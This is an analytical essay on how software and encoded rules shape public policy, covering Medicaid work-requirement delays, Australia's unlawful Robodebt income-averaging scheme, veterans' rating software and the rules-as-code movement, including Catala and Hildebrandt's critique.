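### The grace period

On 13 November CMS let states wait until 1 July 2027 before denying or ending anyone's coverage under the work requirement, but they must still check from January whether people comply. The delay is meant to give states time to test and improve their systems, according to *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026).

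States have until 11 December to decide whether to use the extra time. By 24 November about a dozen had said they would, ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports. Iowa planned to start on 1 December, a month before it had to. An executive at Conduent, another contractor, said many states were prepared but some were vulnerable because of decades-old computer systems or outdated plans. Conduent sells replacements for such systems, so it has an interest in saying this, but other evidence about old systems makes the claim plausible.

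### Software, late rules, missing data or too little time?

The late federal rule would have caused trouble in any office, because the severity test did not exist until June. But a paper office could have waited for the rule and then sent its clerks new instructions. States with large eligibility systems had to start building before they knew the details, so the late rule also wasted work they had already paid for.

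Missing data is mostly a separate problem. Better software could connect eligibility systems to claims systems, which would help a state find people with a qualifying diagnosis. But it could not supply a record of who is too ill to work or how many hours someone volunteered at a food bank. A state has to ask people for that information, and they may not answer.

The deadline was a political choice. States had about 18 months from the signing of the law and only seven from the June rule, which was very little time given that Texas has a waiting list of several years for ordinary changes. A later deadline would have solved much of the problem without any improvement in the software. CMS conceded roughly this in November.

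Willingness also matters, and it is hard to separate from readiness. Nebraska and Iowa both wanted to start early and did. Iowa used a contractor-run system and paid a large bill, while Nebraska relies on government workers to check eligibility, which may have helped. Half the states went to court over the June rule, and a state government that dislikes the policy has little reason to hurry. States must make their choices by 11 December. If those that delay are mainly the ones with the oldest systems, that would suggest software is the obstacle. Software will look more like an excuse if most of them are states that oppose the policy.

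My best reading of the evidence would be too strong if it gave software most of the blame.

Old and heavily customised systems made the job slow and expensive, but the federal government set the deadline and then changed the specification with seven months left.

### Cuts get stuck too

The difficulty of changing encoded rules kept some Florida mothers from their extra ten months of coverage, and it has now given some people up to six more months before they can lose theirs. It hinders governments that want to spend less as much as those that want to spend more. But the work requirements had a national deadline, emergency approvals and a promise of discounts, while clearer letters in Colorado and Florida had to be fitted into whatever hours were left. A determined government can pay to overcome the difficulty, but people who want a letter that explains why they lost their insurance usually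 cannot.

A struggling system can also leave people worse off, depending on how the state treats those whose cases it cannot resolve. A state can keep them covered during the grace period, but in Nebraska they can lose coverage. More than nine in ten people whose coverage came up for renewal there in July and August met the requirement or were exempt, but the state refused 533, according to ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026). Only 43 of them had failed to meet the requirement, while most had not shown that they were working or exempt.

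The 2025 law also tightened the work rules for SNAP, the food aid programme, and by August 2026 participation was 14 per cent lower nationally than in June 2025. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to their own difficulties in implementing the new requirements. Trouble with implementation there seems to have deepened the cut instead of delaying it.

Democrats take control of Congress in January and want to reverse the Medicaid changes, though they would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Switching the requirement off would probably be much easier than building it. States that use the grace period need systems that can check whether people comply without ending their coverage, so after a repeal they could keep running the check that way and remove it later. Restoring coverage to people who had already lost it would be harder.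 As Georgia found with its food aid cases, correcting a rule does not correct the decisions the system has already made, and fixing those can take a separate change request.

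## Australia's Robodebt: an automated rule that resisted correction

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government claimed debts from about 433,000 people under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, using a calculation that its own lawyers had questioned before the scheme began. Unlike American states and the Dutch tax office, which had to wait for software before they could apply new rules, Australian officials got their new rule quickly. They kept applying it long after a tribunal had found it unlawful.

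The scheme was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran it, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and law behind it. Most of the evidence comes from a royal commission that reported in July 2023. Royal commissions are public inquiries with strong powers to obtain documents and testimony.

### The check that Robodebt replaced

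DHS had compared benefit records with tax data for years. People on benefits declared their earnings every fortnight, while employers told the tax office what they had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), when the two figures disagreed, DHS picked the roughly 20,000 files a year most likely to contain a large overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the difference was still unexplained, required the employer to give more detail. DHS might claim a debt only after these checks.

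Officers occasionally used *income averaging*, which spreads total income evenly across fortnights. They usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

For the three financial years from 2010–11, DHS had identified 866,857 possible overpayments. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to check them. Under Robodebt, DHS instead sent people the employer's figure and told them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the program averaged the figure and calculated a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty. DHS left its compliance division's phone number off the letters because the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

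### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then loses the job and lawfully claims benefits for the second half. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

The size of the debt depends on how the benefit falls as income rises. To use invented round figures, let the full benefit be A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Writing *y* for fortnightly income, the benefit *B* is

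*B* = max(0, 500 − 0.5 × max(0, *y* − 100)),

where "max" means the larger of the two figures. With no income, the person is entitled to A$500, which is what they received. With an income of A$1,000, they would be entitled to only A$50. The program therefore finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and the penalty raises the demand to A$6,435. The person actually owes nothing.

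Averaging also lowers the person's assumed income in the first half of the year, but this doesn't help them because they were not claiming benefits then.

The outcome could depend on how precisely the employer had entered the job's dates on a form. If the employer gave exact dates, the program could assign all the earnings to the first half of the year and find no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year. Replying to the letter could also make things worse, because some people confirmed the annual figure online, since it was correct, and the program then averaged it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. To disprove it, people might need payslips from five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

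By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. Under the Social Security Act, their entitlement depended on what they actually earned each fortnight, so that the benefit would support them when they were out of work.

### What officials knew, and when

In February 2015 a briefing told Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, that DSS believed the scheme would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that the departments should develop the scheme. When the proposal reached a Cabinet committee in March, it no longer mentioned averaging or any need for legislation, and it stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The committee approved it on 25 March.

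The Royal Commission found that this wording was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the proposal's history, and that Morrison should have asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later cleared him of corrupt conduct.

The Royal Commission's findings include at least nine warnings, two of them from before the scheme reached Cabinet:

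| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DHS's own analysis shows that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differ from the manually calculated amount | DHS continues to develop the scheme |
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | DHS removes references to averaging from the proposal |
| Mid-2015 | About 60 per cent of people in a pilot do not respond to DHS | A written briefing for the head of DHS goes no further |
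| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raises concerns with her managers and then with the head of DHS | The head of DHS does not engage with them |
| March 2017 | A tribunal finds averaging unlawful | DHS neither appeals nor changes the rule |
| First half of 2017 | The consultants PwC draft a critical report | DHS never takes delivery of it |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises DSS that averaging is not permissible | DSS leaves the advice in draft |
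| March 2019 | The government's solicitors tell DHS that averaging has no legal basis in a case before the Federal Court | DHS recalculates that person's debt and seeks more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches a similar conclusion | Ministers end the practice in November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, could have ended the scheme much earlier. He began an inquiry in January 2017, after many press reports about false debts. DSS first gave him only a new legal opinion, which defended averaging as a last resort. When his office pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the scheme to fix the problem. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised the scheme's many technical faults but accepted that its rules reflected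 the law. Ministers then cited the report whenever anyone questioned whether the scheme was legal.

### Why winning a case did not change the rule

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because averaging could not prove what they had earned. Bill Shorten, the responsible minister in a later government, recalled in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that from 2016 the tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging.

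In each case, DHS did what the tribunal ordered, such as gathering better evidence and recalculating the debt, but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so people could not learn that others had defeated the same calculation. An appeal by DHS would have made the cases public. By not appealing, DHS protected DSS from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

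The official in charge of appeals at DHS told the Royal Commission that she had never read the March 2017 decision, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports. Yet the decision appeared in a summary of cases about the scheme that she sent to the department's chief lawyer in May 2017.

DHS tried something similar in the Federal Court. In the first of two cases in 2019, it recalculated the applicant's debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. That would have let it keep applying the rule to other people.

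The old procedure would have exposed the problem sooner. An officer who phones an employer and learns that the job ended in December can see that the annual average is wrong. After several such calls, the officer will probably complain to a manager, and after enough complaints somebody may change the instructions. Discretion therefore gives an agency information about its own rules, as well as letting staff correct individual cases. After DHS removed the phone calls, it was mostly claimants who learned that the figures were wrong, and each of them saw only one case.

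Keeping officers in the process was not enough, though. In 2015, before the online system was ready, staff ran the scheme by hand and still averaged people's income. Taylor noticed the problem while working on this version and reported it, but she could not make exceptions for thousands of files, and her superiors did not act.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations meant to repair this feedback. It recommended that the benefits agency have a system for spotting tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions, that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions, and that managers respond to what front-line staff report. It also recommended that agencies publish the rules in their automated systems and that a public body audit those systems. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

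### What ended the scheme, and what it cost

The Solicitor-General's advice finally led the government to settle the second court case and stop claiming debts based on averaged tax data alone. It announced the change on 19 November 2019, and lawyers filed a class action the same day. In the settled case, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

The government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion, an average of about A$4,100 per person, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. In May 2020 it promised refunds, after the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a central claim in the class action. It then settled the case for a further A$112 million, and the court approved the settlement in June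 2021.

Documents from the Royal Commission allowed the claimants to reopen the case with a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Up to A$475 million of this is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. Together, the two settlements could cost the government almost 90 per cent of the amount it had wrongly collected, on top of the refunds.

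About 116,000 people had registered for the second settlement by March 2026. They can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after DHS claimed debts from them.

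### How much of this was software?

Officials could evidently alter the program and even switch averaging off for a large group of people, but they kept bringing it back, so the software does not seem to be why averaging lasted. DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to fix some of its faults. From February to August, the department suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not finished the process, and it added a manual step before the program could average anyone's income. Services Australia, as DHS is now called, lists four names for successive versions of the scheme.

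Officials had a strong reason to keep the scheme. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it through Robodebt, and the Royal Commission concluded that the promised savings were impossible without income averaging. Senior officials knew what ministers wanted, and a legal opinion against the scheme would have removed expected savings from the budget and raised the question of why nobody had asked for one earlier.

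How far they deliberately hid the problem is more disputed. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. But he had not seen many of the documents that the Royal Commission later made public. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled DSS staff while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the four other people it investigated, and did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Justice Beach, who approved the second settlement, thought the case that officials had abused their powers was stronger for the period from 2017.

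Budget targets and concealment therefore explain most of the delay, while software explains much of the scale. From September 2016 the online system sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year. An office without computers could have kept an unlawful rule for just as long, but would have applied it to far fewer people.

The system's ordinary faults may also have drawn attention away from averaging, because an organisation fixing bugs can easily believe that it is addressing its critics' concerns. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for DHS in 2017, worked to make the system easier to use but left averaging in place.

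### Quick to introduce, slow to correct

The first full version of the scheme began on 1 July 2015, 14 weeks after the Cabinet committee approved it. Averaging did not end until two years and eight months after the tribunal's decision of March 2017.

The missing legal warning did more than automation to make the quick start possible, since staff ran that first version by hand. If the government had asked parliament for the legislation that DSS thought necessary, it would have had to propose changing people's entitlements retrospectively, which the Royal Commission was certain would have met opposition. Automation then allowed DHS to expand the practice enormously without asking parliament. The American immigration agency also changed a policy by reconfiguring a system when it removed "release" from its detention tool, but its officials did not have to keep contradicting a tribunal.

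The scheme was slow to correct because each person it harmed had to find out that their debt was wrong, collect old payslips and appeal, while the program kept producing new debts from the same formula. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* cites Justice Murphy's observation in *Prygodicz* (2021) that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court for a final answer. Compensation is taking even longer, with the last payments from the second settlement currently expected in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

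### Rules that programmers changed by mistake

Automation can also change a rule without anyone intending it. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes how programmers put wrong rules into American benefit systems, mostly through error or inattention. Colorado's system used more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public consultation required for new regulations. It ended Medicaid coverage for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that appeared in no law. It also refused food aid to people with drug convictions, although Colorado law allowed them to receive it.

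In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' assessments to decide how much home care disabled people needed. It cut the care of a man who had lost a foot because it counted him as having "no foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the algorithm worked, and a federal court stopped them from using it. As with the Australian tribunal cases, this victory did not change the rule elsewhere, and New York was still using the same algorithm in 2020.

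Calo and Citron argue that such systems undermine the reason for having government agencies. Legislatures give agencies power because they expect them to be expert and quick to adapt, and an agency that cannot explain its own program is neither. Their examples come largely from lawsuits, so they do not show how common the problem is. Robodebt only partly fits the argument. DSS had the expertise and used it correctly in 2014, but its senior officials later helped defend the scheme.

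### What a low override rate means

The US Department of Veterans Affairs let staff override its software, which recommends the disability rating that determines how much a veteran receives. In 2014 they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of 1.4 million decisions, according to *Robo-Bureaucrats* (Bailey, 2016), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

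The figure alone is weak evidence of whether staff were doing their job. Two per cent of 1.4 million is 28,000 decisions. Staff may have caught nearly every error if the software was wrong about 28,000 times, but they caught at most one in five if it was wrong 140,000 times, or in a tenth of cases.

The other evidence suggests that staff deferred to the software. Managers pressed staff to accept its ratings so that claims would move faster, and the system reported every override to a supervisor. The software also gave consistently higher ratings than staff had given before, partly because it could not tell when veterans were exaggerating. But the earlier ratings may have been too low, so the difference does not prove that the software was wrong.

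If the rating system was too generous, appeals would not have revealed the problem, since few veterans would challenge a rating for being too high. Bailey cites a warning by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a California Supreme Court judge, that organised groups tend to defend whatever such a system has made normal. Robodebt, by contrast, produced angry claimants and tribunal cases. An agency could find out whether staff are deferring to a generous system only by giving them a random sample of claims to rate without showing them the computer's answer. The same test would suit AI systems that decide cases.

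## Rules as code: can publishing rules as software make them easier to change?

After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that Australian agencies publish the rules in their automated systems. Under *rules as code*, a government goes further and publishes an official, machine-executable version of a rule, ideally drafted together with the legal text. Supporters expect this to make reform easier because legislators could test a change before they vote on it, and everyone who applies the rule could update their software from one source.

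At the moment the same rule often exists in many programs. Three offices of the French tax authority have each had their own income tax program, in three different languages, and American contractors program each Medicaid reform dozens of times. Bernauer and Eisenberg (2022), in *EIGER*, describe the same duplication in business, where every firm has to turn a new regulation into software for itself. (Bernauer works for PwC, which sells advice on such regulations.)

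Under rules as code, a drafter, a policy official and a programmer would write each paragraph of the bill for the invented heating allowance together, once in words and once in code. They would run the code on made-up households and then on anonymised records of real ones. The tests might show that a household loses the full €50 when its monthly income rises from €1,599 to €1,600, and that thousands of households are close to that line. The ministry could then change the bill before parliament votes. Once the law passed, the government would publish both versions, and the benefits agency and advice charities would load the same code.

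Somebody has to decide which version prevails if the written rule and the code conflict. If the written rule prevails, the code is only the government's interpretation of it, and a court can reject it. If the code has the force of law too, a programming mistake stays law until parliament repeals it. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, asks whether such code could count as democratic legislation if neither legislators nor voters can read it.

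### From symbolic logic to the OECD

Lawyers tried to make statutes more logical long before governments had benefit software. From the 1950s, the American legal scholar Layman Allen urged drafters to borrow from symbolic logic. A condition in a statute can mean "if" or "if and only if", so a passage with *N* conditions can have 2^*N* readings. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) recounts how Allen found eight possible readings of a short passage on when a seller may cancel a sale. Courts tended to adopt only one, because other sections of the statute made the meaning clear.

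In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a program based on the British Nationality Act 1981, which determines who is a British citizen. They wrote it in Prolog, a language in which programmers state logical rules and the computer works out what follows. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) starts its account of hand-built executable law with this program. The program was a research project, not a government system, and it could not settle every question in the Act. For example, applicants for citizenship must be of "good character", and someone still had to tell the program whether they were.

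The idea took much of its current form in *Cracking the Code*, a 2020 report by James Mohun and Alex Roberts for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They proposed that governments produce a machine-readable version of their rules alongside the text, so that firms and agencies would not each have to write their own.

### What the projects delivered

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces rules as code to New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. Policy officials, drafters and programmers worked together to rework existing laws, including one on rebates for local property taxes. They agreed on what each concept meant, then charted the decisions, then wrote the text and code. This way of working was probably the most reusable result.

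New South Wales published its first machine-readable regulation in 2020. The regulation covers community gaming, such as charity raffles and bingo, and it suits this format because many of its rules depend on simple facts, such as who runs the game and how much the prizes are worth. The state presented the project as a way to make compliance easy. That helps a club secretary plan a raffle, but it does not necessarily make the regulation easier to amend.

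Both projects used OpenFisca, a free program for calculating taxes and benefits that French government economists started in 2011. OpenFisca stores each rate and threshold with the dates on which it applied, so it can calculate what someone owes under last year's law, this year's law or a proposal. The French National Assembly used it to build LexImpact, a simulator that lets users change the income tax bands and see the estimated effect on typical households and on revenue. Of all these projects, LexImpact comes closest to testing reforms before enactment. However, it is best at changes to parameters such as rates and thresholds, and the government must still update the program that sends out tax bills separately.

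French researchers reverse-engineered that program and found 80,000 lines in the authority's language M and 6,000 lines written by hand in C, a general-purpose language. The C code directly altered tens of thousands of variables that any part of the program could use. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) reports that programmers had relied on workarounds to implement the latest changes in tax law, and that the authority was losing people who understood the system.

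The researchers built a new compiler, Mlang, which keeps the existing rules in M and replaces the software underneath them. If the French approach works, programmers can write a new tax rule once, in M, and use it before and after the switch to Mlang. The Dutch tax office, by contrast, has to program some reforms twice while it rewrites its old systems.

Outsiders could read the tax authority's published rules but could not calculate a tax bill correctly from them. The authority had released its M code, but not the part of the system that runs this code several times with different settings to produce the real calculation. The researchers had to invent a second language to describe the missing part.

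In 2020 they announced that the authority was officially moving to Mlang. By September 2022 Mlang had passed all of the authority's private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021, according to MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, the project's public page. This showed that Mlang gives the same answers as the old program, but both could still be wrong about the law. The project archived its public code on 30 January 2026. Developers archive code when they abandon it or move it elsewhere, so this doesn't show whether Mlang now calculates French tax bills.

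Some of the same researchers, who had seen the problems that arise when lawyers and programmers work apart, also designed the Catala language for legal texts. *Catala* describes how France tried three times to modernise its military payroll, which handles 174 bonuses and supplements. The contractors' programmers were cut off from the people who knew the military statutes, some families received a payment of three cents, and the government had to scrap the system. The French tax administration has since used Catala to code parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. But the version 1.0.0 release notes in OCaml's *package catala* still describe Catala as a research project with an unstable compiler.

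These results are mostly about accuracy, and none is an example of a faster or cheaper reform. Catala's designers tested whether the language could express complicated law. In Observatoire IA Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, they say they started from faulty tax and benefit programs that nobody could check. COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's research project, lists the benefits they claim as code that mirrors the law, fewer ambiguities, and legal effects that people can understand, and does not list faster amendments.

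*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that much of the work on rules as code appears only on project pages and in conference presentations. This makes it hard to tell which projects lasted and what they saved. A good test would compare how long similar amendments take to get from the vote to the first correct payment in an agency that uses rules as code and in one that does not. Without such evidence, the argument that rules as code speeds up reform depends on how the code is organised.

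### One amendment in two programs

*Catala* takes its main example from section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit people make from selling their home. Paragraph (a) requires the seller to have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b)(1) limits the exemption to $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the limit to $500,000 for couples who file a joint return and meet certain conditions.

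In 2007 Congress added another exception, paragraph (b)(4). A widow or widower who has not remarried now also gets the $500,000 limit if the sale is within two years of the death and the couple met the conditions just before the death. A qualifying seller with a profit of $400,000 would previously have paid tax on $150,000 of it, and now pays nothing.

Suppose an old program used the limit in two places. In this invented and simplified code, `couple_ok` means that the couple meets the conditions:

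```
-- calculate the tax
if joint_return and couple_ok then
    taxable = max(0, profit - 500000)
else
    taxable = max(0, profit - 250000)

-- thousands of lines later: choose returns to audit
if exempt_profit > 250000 and not joint_return then
    send_to_audit
```

To add the new exception, a programmer has to edit both:

```
-- calculate the tax
if (joint_return and couple_ok)
   or (widowed and years_since_death <= 2
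       and couple_ok_before_death) then
    taxable = max(0, profit - 500000)
else
    taxable = max(0, profit - 250000)

-- thousands of lines later: choose returns to audit
if exempt_profit > 250000 and not joint_return
   and not (widowed and years_since_death <= 2
            and couple_ok_before_death) then
    send_to_audit
```

A programmer who finds only the first place will give a widow the correct tax bill and then send her to the auditors.

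In code that mirrors the statute, each paragraph has its own entry, and the amendment adds one more:

```
-- paragraph (b)(1)
cap = 250000

-- paragraph (b)(2)(A)
exception: cap = 500000
    if joint_return and couple_ok

-- paragraph (b)(4), added in 2007
exception: cap = 500000
    if widowed and years_since_death <= 2
       and couple_ok_before_death
```

The tax calculation and the audit check both look up `cap`, so neither has to change. In Catala, the text of each paragraph of law appears directly above its code, so a lawyer can compare them. Old programs can make this comparison impossible. A 2022 French article, also called *Catala*, quotes an expression from the income tax program and says only the person who wrote the expression could know which article of law it implements.

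Catala also detects some conflicts between exceptions. If two exceptions apply and the code does not rank them, Catala stops with an error. For example, both exceptions above might apply to a widow who sells her home in the year of her husband's death, because she can usually still file a joint return for that year. The overlap is harmless here because both limits are $500,000. If Congress had chosen different limits, an error during drafting would have shown that the bill needed a sentence saying which one applied.

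Other languages for regulations mix exceptions into the general rule. EIGER, the language that Bernauer and Eisenberg designed, expresses a set of international tax rules for large companies. In their sample code, an exception from Article 5.1.3 is one line inside the rule for Article 5.1.1. A programmer who knows to look there can easily change it.

A careful programmer could also store the limit once in an ordinary programming language, so much of the advantage comes from good organisation. Universal Credit's team changed its rates quickly without a special language. Code that mirrors the statute mainly helps the next programmer, who can find what to change by reading the statute. It helps less when a reform changes the statute's structure. If Congress taxed husbands and wives separately, programmers would have to rework most of the entries.

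The program also has to keep the old rule for a while. Congress applied the new exception only to sales after 2007, so anyone checking an earlier sale needed the previous version. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* tests encoded versions of such transitional provisions, using Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized.

### How much of a reform is code?

The rule itself may be a small part of the software that applies it. The French family benefit took about 1,500 lines to write in Catala, while the agency that pays it has had some 6.9 million lines of COBOL for its benefits. Even allowing for the other benefits, much of that code presumably handles tasks like storing records, making payments and printing letters.

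Publishing the rule does not provide the data either. To apply the exception for widows, the tax authority needs to know when the spouse died and whether the couple met the conditions at that time. If its forms do not collect this information, someone has to change them.

Rules as code would therefore have helped little in several of the earlier cases. Published code would not have made Britain's older benefit systems safer to update, and about fifty American state systems would still have had to incorporate Sasse's cap. Medicaid looks more promising because many contractors encode the same federal rules, but the states' systems are so customised that adapting shared code might take nearly as long as writing new code.

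There is also a shortage of people to write the code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that few people know both law and logic well enough to draft laws as code from the start. Bernauer and Eisenberg get around this by pairing a programmer who writes the code with an expert who only has to read it. Language models could do some of the writing. But *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) reports that when researchers used one to encode an article of the EU's data protection law, some of the model's simplifications changed the scope of key terms.

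### Hildebrandt's argument that code freezes the future

Even if parliament could change an encoded rule within days, Hildebrandt would object, because she worries about what happens to the rule's meaning between amendments.

A program needs exact terms, so the programmer has to choose one meaning for each word in the statute. With written law, parliament passes the text, officials apply it, and courts make the final decision on what it means. Code combines "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke", in her phrase, so the programmer's reading takes effect for everyone at once, before any court has considered it.

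Writing rules as code leaves less room for people to contest a decision. Legal texts are full of terms that people can interpret differently, such as "reasonable" and "good faith". Hildebrandt sees this openness as a protection, because it lets a person argue that a rule means something else in their case and obliges the authority to give reasons. She fears that coded rules will force people to describe their lives in categories they do not recognise and let them appeal only on points the system can process.

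The programmer also has to foresee the cases. Say the heating allowance program counts everyone registered at an address as one household. A woman falls ill, and her sister registers there for three months to nurse her. The sister's wage takes the household over the income limit, and the allowance stops. A clerk or a tribunal could decide that a temporary carer is not part of the household, but the program will exclude her only if somebody thought of carers in advance. The programmer can add exceptions as new cases arise. Hildebrandt argues that such additions will always lag behind events, whereas an open term can cover a case that nobody expected.

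She does not think machine learning solves this. A model learns from past cases, and someone still has to specify in advance how the system should respond to its output. She expects more people to sue over misclassified cases, which would make the systems less efficient. Legislatures might then restrict the right to sue.

Her argument is about a different kind of freezing from the delays in the Netherlands or the American states. Written law changes when parliament amends it, or when courts and officials start to read it differently. Rules as code could make amendment easier but reinterpretation harder. Britain could suspend Universal Credit's minimum income floor through guidance in 2020 because the rule left a judgement to officials. If that judgement had been written into software, the ministry would probably have had to change the code at the busiest time in the system's history.

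### Replies to Hildebrandt

Statutes also bind future decisions. Once Congress writes $250,000 into the tax code, no court can read it as $300,000 because house prices have risen. Catala's designers limit their claims to areas such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, where the law mostly describes a calculation and leaves little to judgement. Courts already had less freedom to adapt the rules in those areas.

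The people who wrote the Catala program still had some freedom, though. Section 121 applies only to a "principal residence", and which home qualifies is debatable when someone divides the year between two. The program takes as input the dates on which the person used the home as a principal residence, so someone else has to decide what qualifies. It counts two years as 730 days, following a regulation that defines a year as 365 days. It also states explicitly that the two years of ownership and the two years of residence need not overlap, which the statute only implies.

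Choices like these are easier to challenge when they are printed next to the law. *Programming Languages and Law* similarly argues that a clearer language for French income tax would make the calculation more reliable and let people debate the tax in new ways. I find this the most convincing reply for benefits and taxes.

Hildebrandt compares code with a text that courts interpret. But most large benefit agencies already run on code, so the practical alternative to published code is usually code that nobody outside the agency can read.

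Ződi and Bódig (2025) argue in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* that Hildebrandt and like-minded scholars exaggerate how new the problem is. They say these scholars have in mind fields such as contract and criminal law, where people have much freedom in how they comply and courts gradually work out what a duty involves. But modern states also issue masses of technical regulation, such as rules requiring a particular kind of fire alarm in a building. Such rules tell people step by step what to do and leave little to argue about. They multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s, so in this respect code continues an older trend.

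They also insist that people remain in control. In one of their examples, GPS keeps a golf cart on a permitted path. The driver can no longer break the rule, so the law has to guide whoever sets up the carts. Human control is reassuring if the person in charge answers to voters, but less so if a state has to buy each change from a contractor, as Florida does.

Their article only partly answers Hildebrandt, because it covers technology that makes breaking a rule impossible and sets aside automated decisions about benefits. They also agree with her that courts lose some of their influence on how the law develops when code prevents disputes.

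Programmers can also deliberately leave open terms to people. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (Crafa, 2022) presents Stipula, a programming language for private contracts. A Stipula contract can refer matters such as good faith or diligent care to an outside authority. In one example, a customer trying out a digital product must not publish the results during the fixed trial period, and the seller must answer questions within ten hours. Software cannot reliably check either promise, so the contract names an authority to decide whether someone has broken one.

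In this example the authority can only give the customer's money to the seller or return it to the customer, minus a 10 per cent fee. It cannot divide the money between them. A person makes the judgement, but the contract fixes the possible outcomes in advance. A government could make the same mistake with the heating allowance if it let an official decide whether the sister belongs to the household but gave the official no way to pay half the allowance, or pay it for two of the three months.

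Human judgement also costs money and brings back some of the unevenness that led governments to automate. Officials may rarely exercise it if managers discourage overrides, as they did with disability ratings for American veterans. Hildebrandt accepts that code could work if people can appeal on open-ended grounds such as "unreasonableness". She and the supporters of rules as code still disagree, largely about whether governments will keep allowing such appeals once they become expensive.

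### Will drafters avoid rules that are hard to encode?

Rules as code could narrow reform before anyone proposes it. For example, the team drafting the insulation supplement might learn that no register lists poorly insulated homes, but that one lists the year each home was built. The programmer might then suggest paying the €20 to every household in a building from before 1975. The code would be simple, the tests would pass and the scheme could start in spring, but it would pay people in renovated old houses and miss those in a draughty one from 1980. Parliament would never hear about the original idea, so nobody could say that software had blocked it.

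Some governments encourage drafters to think this way. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018, and its guidance favours objective criteria where a case does not need an official's judgement. The lawyers who drafted Britain's Universal Credit regulations also took advice from the system's designers. Congress's choice of the flat $600 shows that ease of programming can change a reform's substance, although the obstacle there was old software rather than a drafting method.

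But politicians also adopt rules that are very hard to encode, like the severity test in the Medicaid work requirement and the Dutch tax on actual investment returns. In both cases the government had strong reasons to prefer the harder rule. I expect drafters to give way to programmers mostly on details that no minister cares about, such as whether a temporary carer counts as part of a household.

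Some people may also defend vague wording. Ma and Wilson note that uncertainty about what a word means is often deliberate, while uncertainty about how the parts of a sentence fit together is often accidental. A coalition that cannot agree on a definition of "poorly insulated" may use the phrase to postpone the argument. Encoding the bill would force the parties to have that argument before the vote, which might lead to a better law or prevent one from passing.

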